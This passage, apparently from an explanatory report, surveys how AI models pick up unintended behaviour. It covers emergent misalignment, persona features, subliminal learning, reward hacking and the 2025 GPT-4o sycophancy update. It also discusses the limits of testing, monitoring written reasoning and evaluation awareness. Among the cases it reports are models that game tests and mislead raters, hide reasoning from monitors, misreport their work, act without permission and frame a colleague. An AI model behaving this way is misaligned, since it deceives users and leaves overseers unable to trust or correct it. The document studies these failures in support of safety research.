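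The researchers compared the activity of the model's features before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They took the 1,000 most promising features whose activity had risen and tested each by adding it to the model's activations or subtracting it. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, while subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including one that responded to long passages of joke advice.

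Subtracting the feature for a villain's voice reduced a model's misaligned answers, and the feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. These results are more telling than the villainous answers that came from adding the feature, which are not very surprising. The feature could also serve as an early warning, because its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, while the ordinary misalignment test still gave a score of zero.

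Other teams have found similar features in openly available models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four such models and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% by strengthening individual features. Nadaf studied a single 14-billion-parameter model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he identified a small set of directions in the model that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, then blocked them throughout the fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the block may have prevented it from learning that behaviour at all, rather than stopping the behaviour from spreading.

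One of Nadaf's results also counts against the author account. When he repeated Betley's comparison, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the model trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. If the account were right, the stated purpose of the code should have mattered most, but the educational purpose did not reduce misaligned answers. He did find a small difference in the direction of the first training step. Perhaps the contrast appears only in larger models, as Schreiber and Goldstein's results on size suggest, but the educational control is not strong evidence until it has held up in more models.

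Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that the effect is ordinary generalisation from similar cases. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they used the model's activations before harmful fine-tuning to measure how close each of 822 test questions was to the training data. Closer questions tended to get worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ordered the questions perfectly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning predict how well aligned the answers will be afterwards.

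Li and colleagues rewrote the datasets in another format without changing their content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer functions that return it. This alone cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. When they instead instructed an ordinary model to play an evil character, they found no relation between distance and bad answers.

These results are easier to reconcile with a partial shift in behaviour that shows mostly on questions resembling the training data. They are hard to reconcile with fine-tuning replacing the helpful assistant with a villain, because a villain would behave badly on every topic. A defender of the author account could also argue that reckless code is weaker evidence about its author than reckless advice to a patient, but this argument is a little too convenient without a way to measure the strength of the evidence.

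*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes another explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to tell personas apart. It found that misaligned models played assigned characters more crudely and less consistently. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the author account does not predict how coherent the new persona will be. The rival explanations are also hard to test against one another because they are based on different models and training methods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tries to address this with a common benchmark that pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless counterpart. For now, the author account is useful for deciding which side effects to look for, but it predicts their strength poorly.

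### Stopping early and training again

Developers can sometimes avoid misalignment without losing the skill they are training for by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning on insecure code and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, stopping earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. This did not work with the medical data, where misalignment appeared early and grew as the model learned the task.

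Further training can also undo the damage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code, and about 120 examples brought it back to normal. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick repairs. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found that emergent misalignment itself is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. This weakens the claim that it is a deep fact about language models, but it also makes the misalignment harder for developers to foresee.

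Wang and colleagues also admit that their case was easy, because they already knew which behaviour to look for and had questions that triggered it.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In the experiments so far, a careful reader could at least have seen that the training data were wrong or odd. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported cases where the data look like nothing at all, and named the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment and describe its steps:

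1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love some animal, such as cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

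In one test by Nief and colleagues, the share of a student model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% after the student trained on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Cloud and colleagues also transferred misalignment between models this way, using data that never mentioned it.

The likely explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, in a way that depends on its particular parameters. The student starts with the same parameters. Many adjustments would make it reproduce the lists, and one that comes easily also makes it love wolves. This would explain why, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the effect requires teacher and student to start from the same parameters and disappears when the numbers are shuffled. The lists contain no hidden message that another model could read.

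Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them, and only when the addition was neither too small nor too large. When they trained all the parameters, the effect vanished. Context mattered too. The 50.4% came from a student tested with the same standing instructions it had during fine-tuning, and without them the figure was 12.9%. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), two Llama models hardly changed. Cloud and colleagues did get reliable results from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply.

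Newer experiments suggest that models can pass on more than a preference for certain animals this way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduces the effect using computer code instead of numbers and finds that a single direction in the activations carries it. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at counting letters in a list of words. The teacher, which had been trained specifically for this task, scored 95.2%. Developers commonly train new models on text from older ones, and filtering that text by topic would not remove such effects.

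### Side effects of ordinary training data

All these experiments used small, uniform, purpose-built datasets, while a commercial developer mixes data of many kinds. Mixing dilutes the effect. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers among 6,000 examples and saw misalignment once about a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. Natural text also seems to be safer than made-up dialogue. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even when the documents strongly activated the persona features, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same documents did cause it. If the author account is right, this may be because an answer in the assistant's own voice is stronger evidence about the assistant than a stranger's essay is.

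The problem has also occurred in companies' products. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic traced increased dishonesty in its model Claude Opus 4.7 to a dataset for teaching business skills, and discovered this only after releasing the model. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) documents a milder, related failure, in which released models use a learned behaviour in the wrong context. The study used an automated search to find such mistakes. When the misplaced refusals it found were tested more closely, all were confirmed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search looked specifically for failures, these rates don't measure how often users encounter them.

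Ye and colleagues investigated how common such data could be. They used an automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that read more or less like ordinary post-training data. Each made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as threatening the user or resisting shutdown. Of these datasets, 72% had the same side effect on all five other models the team tried. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not appear when the team repeated the training.

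Ye and colleagues then asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read samples from 64 of the datasets and name a behaviour that each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. The researchers knew that a side effect existed and had a list of eight to choose from, which is much more than a developer knows before an ordinary training run. A language model was right 86% of the time, but much of that score came from answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. That behaviour may be less sinister than it sounds, because Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mostly made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with a stock disclaimer.

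## How rewards and human ratings lead to behaviour nobody asked for

In the fine-tuning experiments, models learned from prepared answers, whereas reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts. Developers steer the model through this score, called the reward, which almost always stands in for something they can't measure directly. They want true answers, but often they can record only whether a person approved of an answer.

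Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three rewards that are easy to confuse. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

- The oracle reward is what developers really want, such as correctness as judged by several experts with unlimited time. It costs too much to collect for every attempt.
- The human reward is the rating that one person gives in a few minutes.
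- The training reward is a cheap automatic score that imitates those ratings. It often comes from a second network, a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

Training optimises a system only for its training reward. Human raters in a hurry overlook subtle errors and tend to favour answers that are long, assertive or flattering, and a reward model trained on their ratings learns to score answers the same way.

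Reward misspecification means that the reward differs from what the developers intended. Wen and colleagues cite a boat that an OpenAI team trained in 2016 to play a racing game. It learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly because hitting targets earned points. More practice would only have made it better at circling. More varied levels could correct the behaviour of the agent that ran past the coin because its reward was correct.

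### A rater who likes confidence

Suppose that half of a model's answers to hard questions are nonsense, 45% are right but plainly worded, and 5% are wrong but confident. A hurried rater approves 10% of the nonsense, 60% of the plain right answers and 70% of the confident wrong ones. In each round, training makes each kind of answer more or less common according to its approval rate:

new share = old share × approval rate ÷ average approval rate

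The average approval rate starts at 35.5%, so after one round the plain right answers make up 0.45 × 0.6 ÷ 0.355, or 76%.

| Rounds of training | Nonsense | Plain and right | Confident and wrong | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 36% |
| 3 | 0% | 85% | 15% | 61% |
| 10 | 0% | 66% | 34% | 63% |
| 20 | 0% | 29% | 71% | 67% |
| 30 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 69% |

For three rounds, training does what the developer hoped, because the rater can recognise nonsense. Once the nonsense has gone, approval can rise further only because the rater mistakenly favours confident wrong answers over plain right ones. Each round multiplies the odds of a confident wrong answer against a plain right one by 7/6, which compounds to a factor of about 100 over 30 rounds. A developer who watched only the approval rate would see it improve throughout.

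Real training does not follow this rule exactly, and a developer who checked some answers against the truth could stop after the third round. But a measure generally becomes less accurate once it is the target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Weak optimisation mostly removes faults that the measure detects, while stronger optimisation goes on to find cases that the measure gets wrong. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable models find more of these cases.

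### Convincing without being correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real raters, using two tasks with reliable answers so they could compare the raters' approval with correctness. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote Python programs.

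For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments on similar questions, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

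The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes for each program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
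|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. Instead, training had changed the answers. The reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, such a program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program, which the evaluator rejected, passed 58.3%.

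The researchers also trained models on the oracle reward. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the gap between the rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. A model could learn to mislead people without intending to, because training reinforces persuasive wrong answers that score well.

The models were small, even for 2024, and the evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Readers with more time or expertise might have done better. But the reward models were ordinary, and nobody had designed them to encourage misleading answers. Bengio and colleagues use this result to explain how a badly chosen goal can cause a system to become misaligned.

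### The flattering update

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

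The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so the role of the buttons is plausible but unproven.

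Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests that governed releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

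The trial was very unlikely to catch the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, whether users liked the answers, and so had the same bias. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI realised that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the metrics look good.

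### Cheating at code, and what followed

In November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks can make a model misbehave elsewhere. The researchers first taught the models about some cheats, either in their instructions or by fine-tuning them on invented documents that described the cheats. They then gave the models tasks from Anthropic's own training and rewarded them for passing tests that the cheats could defeat. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to cheat and, without being rewarded for it, also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. The effect resembles the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code.

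Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy that the Anthropic team tried. During training, the instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, and the permission can even speed this up, but the wider misbehaviour does not follow. One explanation, from the author account, is that a program that cheats with permission is not evidence of a malicious author.

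Outside researchers have reproduced the cheating more easily than the wider misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK's AI Security Institute with four openly available models. When the instructions described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most training settings. Wider misbehaviour was inconsistent, and the most misaligned of these models averaged between 4% and 6.4% across six tests.

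When the researchers taught the cheats through documents instead, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and scored between 5.7% and 12.8%, while the two GPT-OSS models did not learn to cheat. Much of the Olmo models' score came from a single test, in which an AI trading assistant can gain a larger role by framing a human colleague for a legal violation. One model framed the colleague 65% of the time, so the averages depend heavily on the choice of tests. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit in the one model they tried it on.

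Jose and Stastny did see a benefit from inoculation prompting. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model became more misaligned as it learned to cheat, but with inoculation prompting its misalignment stayed close to that of models that never cheated.

They also tried inoculating the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 per run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated views were a poor guide to how later training would affect it.

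Even where inoculation prompting works, it may not remove the problem entirely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that it removed misbehaviour on standard tests, but some returned when instructions resembled those used in training, even if the new instructions were harmless or had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training data were the model's own answers or included written reasoning, which is closer to how companies train models. These were fine-tuning experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

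The same study suggests that the earlier repairs to models fine-tuned on insecure code were less complete than they seemed. After training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such models passed standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to requests that looked like code. GPT-4.1, trained on the educational version of the insecure code, also misbehaved when questions resembled its training data.

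### How often models cheat

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models research tasks without telling them to cheat. They found reward hacking in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended tasks and 2.9% of attempts at narrow, well-defined ones. These rates come from tests of finished models, and companies' ordinary users may see quite different rates. A single figure for how often models cheat would mean little, because the rate was about ten times higher on open-ended tasks than on narrow ones.

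*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes reward hacking as a leading concern among people who develop evaluations. A model that finds a loophole in a test gets a score that doesn't reflect its abilities, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could then go unnoticed until people are using the model.

The evidence on older systems was thinner. Uuk and colleagues rated reward hacking "weakly plausible" based on two studies of models from before mid-2025. In those studies, models went from simple gaming of a task to tampering with the reward. Standard remedies did not fully prevent the tampering, but it was rare. The reviewers found no confirmation that this happens under natural conditions. The GPT-4o update shows that ratings can distort a released product, though flattering users is far from tampering with a reward.

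### Whether this is learning from large datasets

Hinton warned about unexpected behaviour that systems learn from the data they analyse. In reinforcement learning, much of that data does not exist until training starts. The model generates its own examples, and the reward determines which ones influence it. The set of tasks does not have to be large, as Jose and Stastny showed with 103 problems. Developers cannot inspect the model's examples before training, but they can inspect them afterwards and use each attempt's score to choose which to read first.

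Large datasets still matter because some rewards come directly from them, as with the votes on Chatbot Arena and the thumbs-up data from ChatGPT, and because they influence what a model tries. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) describes an environment where a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the test that checks the solution. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed cheating, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task.

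The link between cheating and misalignment probably also comes from training data. Jose and Stastny found that training a model on invented documents could teach it a new association, for example between reward hacking and a particular ethical stance, and that the model showed this stance once it learned to cheat. It was hard to override the model's existing association between reward hacking and misalignment this way. Hinton's description therefore fits only in part, because the reward selects the behaviour, but the text the model was trained on earlier affects what else comes with that behaviour.

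### The case for calling these ordinary bugs

An engineer could reasonably call all of this debugging. Software has always followed its specification rather than its author's intent, and people correct the specification when the two differ. The boat's circling was obvious to anyone who watched it. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Anthropic published a remedy along with the problem. Wen and colleagues' control also supports this view, because a better reward removed most of the fault.

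This reply is good when someone can check the result independently of the reward. Reward hacking on a mathematics problem is a nuisance, but a reliable answer key exposes it. The reply is weaker when human approval is the only measure available. Wen and colleagues point out that developers usually catch bad training by looking at a few examples, but that the answers that mislead raters can also mislead developers. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

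*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reward hacking is no longer a collection of separate bugs, because any reward reduces many wishes to one score and large models can reason about how people evaluate them. The survey seems right about the cause but seems to overstate the consequences, since a fault with a general cause can still be easy to fix each time it appears, as the flattery apparently was. Faults are harder to fix in long research projects or advice on a person's life, where nobody has a correct answer to check against and the work may have misled the person judging it.

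## How far unexpected behaviour can be found and removed before release

OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made its model flatter users, but the model had already reached the public. To find such a fault before release, a developer can test the model's behaviour, read the reasoning it writes before answering, or examine its internal calculations. Each method finds some faults but misses others.

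### Testing behaviour

The simplest tests are fixed tasks with a rule for judging the result. Because the tasks stay the same, a developer can compare one model with the next, notice a fault that has got worse and check whether a repair worked. OpenAI's fixed tests check, for example, whether agents get round restrictions, mislead users, act without permission or conceal an obstacle that stopped them from finishing a job, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on a post that OpenAI published on 3 December 2026.

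OpenAI accepts that fixed tests cover only known risks in selected environments, and says it wants models to behave well in "far more situations than we can ever test", so it also uses AI agents to search for violations of its rules. These auditors can find faults that neither fixed tests nor ordinary use would reveal, but their success depends on their methods, access and resources. If an auditor gets a model to leak a password on the five-hundredth try, the developer learns that a leak is possible, but not how many users will see one.

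The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly established in 2025, points out two further weaknesses in testing. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Companies also design most of the safety tests used to evaluate them, while government experts mainly see the results that developers share.

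### What 10,000 tests can show

Even a flawless test will usually miss a rare fault. Suppose that a fault occurs once in a million uses, and that a developer runs 10,000 independent tests that resemble ordinary use and would reveal the fault if it occurred. Each test has a 0.999999 chance of passing without incident, so:

chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − 0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%

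A fault that occurs once in a million uses would occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. The UN panel estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, so there are at least a billion uses a week.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance that 10,000 tests reveal it | Expected cases in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
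| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

A developer would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million uses. If the developer finds no faults in 10,000 tests, they can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300,000 faults in a billion uses.

Developers are more likely to find a rare fault if they write tests that provoke it. If the right provocation makes a one-in-a-million fault a thousand times more common, 10,000 tests will almost certainly reveal it. But developers have to know which fault to provoke. A one-in-a-million fault that remains after testing would occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses, which is tolerable if the result is a rude reply but not if an agent deletes a company's records.

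### Reading the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and reading it can reveal a plan that the final result would not show. There is far too much of this text for people to read, so developers usually have another model check it.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, shows how useful monitoring can be. AI agents tried to repair faults in other models, and a monitor afterwards scanned all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that random variation would raise its score. One agent wrote that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents worked out in writing how to describe a banned method so that the reviewer would approve it.

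Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects what drives the behaviour, and a model can reach a high-scoring answer without writing down everything that led to it. The UN panel calls the approach promising, provided that the reasoning is faithful and people can understand it.

Reading a model's reasoning has become a less reliable way to check its behaviour in OpenAI's latest models. The AI news site Transformer cites the system card (OpenAI's published safety findings) for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. It reports that Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. OpenAI found that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests,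 according to the system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He expects that reading the reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors that also see a model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Examining the internals

A developer can also look at a model's activations. The UN panel gives the example of a classifier that estimates whether a model is being honest. To build one, researchers collect answers they know to be honest or dishonest, record the activations behind each, and train a small program to tell the two groups apart. They then run it on new answers. Activations may reveal something that a model leaves out of its written reasoning.

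But the classifier learns to detect only the kind of dishonesty in its examples, which may be why the detector Wen and colleagues tried failed on their own model. It is also difficult to find unexpected behaviour without knowing what to look for. Wang and colleagues had an advantage because they knew which training had gone wrong before they looked for its effects inside GPT-4o.

Companies also rarely let outsiders see a commercial model's activations. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. This provides some of the independent checking that the UN panel found lacking, though OpenAI still controls the access.

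### Models that recognise a test

Tests are a reliable guide to a model's behaviour after release only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes this less certain. If a fault occurs in one use in 1,000, for example, 10,000 tests are almost certain to reveal it. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and does not show the fault in them, only 1,000 tests are informative, and the chance of finding the fault falls to 63%. If it recognises 99%, the chance is about 10%, although users would encounter the fault as often as before.

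Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. By July, the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) listed this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the behaviours that are "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice", and called for tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, which Transformer had already described as remarkably aware. Evaluators can count only the signs they see, and as thezvi points out, GPT-6 Astra could also recognise a test silently.

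Evaluation awareness may make a model look either better or worse in tests than it is in real use, which makes the results harder to interpret. According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI found that models with a stronger tendency to reason about the test itself, which it calls metagaming, heeded warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Perhaps a model that takes a warning to be part of an exercise has less reason to obey it. The finding covers one kind of behaviour and comes from the developer. In response, OpenAI is trying to make its tests as realistic as possible.

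### Automated repair of ten known faults

Developers are getting much better at reducing faults they can measure. Chen and colleagues chose ten such faults, including flattery, deception, reward hacking, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. The rules barred them from training on test questions or on answers written by a stronger model.

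The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gap closed and takes the corresponding root. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

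The agents reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in an audit where another model acted out difficult situations over several turns. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

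A test on a much larger model was also encouraging. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score in the audit to 65%. After Anthropic's full training, the released version scored 72%.

The complete system of agents reduced flattery but did not remove it, closing 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap in two comparisons. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a common source of new faults. They also point out that agents cannot work on a fault that is unknown or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Some faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and nobody can run millions of tests of that length.

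### The model OpenAI did not release

Testing led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. The company announced the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, and that the model sometimes inaccurately reported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model carried on with tasks without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

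The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, which may be part of the same change. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between an agent that gives up too easily and one that pushes past its limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the deterioration.

This is good evidence that testing works and that a company will sometimes act on the results at a commercial cost, as OpenAI had promised to do after its flattering update. But OpenAI already tested for the kinds of faults found in GPT-6.1 Astra, and they were common enough to show up. Stopping a release also doesn't prevent harm during training or internal use, where some of the year's most serious failures happened.

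Removing the faults proved harder than finding them. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of its inaccurate reporting. The model it released instead, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a milder form of the same problem. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

### Whether the faults are shrinking

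The UN panel reported in July 2026 that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In a statement published with the report (United Nations, 2026), the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, extended the point to catastrophic harm from more capable systems. The lack of a guarantee does not show that failure is likely. Regulators approve medicines on the strength of trials, without proof that no patient will be harmed. Tests of AI are less reassuring because an AI system, unlike a medicine, may recognise that it is being tested, and because, as the panel notes, AI has no equivalent of the independent testing that the pharmaceutical industry must pass.

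OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding tool. Even a perfect result on 54,000 independent tasks would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 18,000. Mint also reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install).

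A lower rate of observed faults can mean that the model has improved or that the tests detect less, because:

observed rate = true rate × share of faults that the tests detect

If tests detect 80% of faults and find them in 2% of tasks, the true rate is 2.5%. If tests on the next model find faults in 1% of tasks but detect just 40% of them, the true rate is still 2.5%. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes this problem in Astra, which could score better on alignment tests while becoming harder to monitor.

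Developers can estimate what share of faults their methods detect by planting some and counting how many are found, but natural faults may be harder to detect than planted ones. For common faults that someone has named and can measure, the evidence favours real improvement, though this can reverse from one model to the next, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody knows whether rare or unnamed faults are becoming more or less common. There is also too little evidence to say that they are just better hidden, because a model that can disguise its reasoning in a test does not necessarily do so in ordinary use. But a good test score is weaker evidence if the model recognises tests, and OpenAI's newest models do so more often.

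## What control and autonomy mean, and what it is to lose control

A fault that testing missed does limited harm if people notice it while the system is in use and act in time. Control over an AI system is the ability to observe what the system does, correct it and stop it. Whether people have that ability depends partly on how fast the system works.

Suppose that an agent is tidying a customer database and starts deleting good records at 100 a minute. An automatic check runs every ten minutes, the person on duty takes five minutes to work out what is wrong, and cutting off the agent takes one more. In the worst case:

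records lost = speed × (time to sense + time to decide + time to stop) = 100 × (10 + 5 + 1) = 1,600

An agent ten times as fast would delete 16,000 records before the same people stopped it. Checking every minute would reduce the losses to 700 records for the slower agent and 7,000 for the faster one. Stopping the agent does not restore the records, so the company also needs a separate copy.

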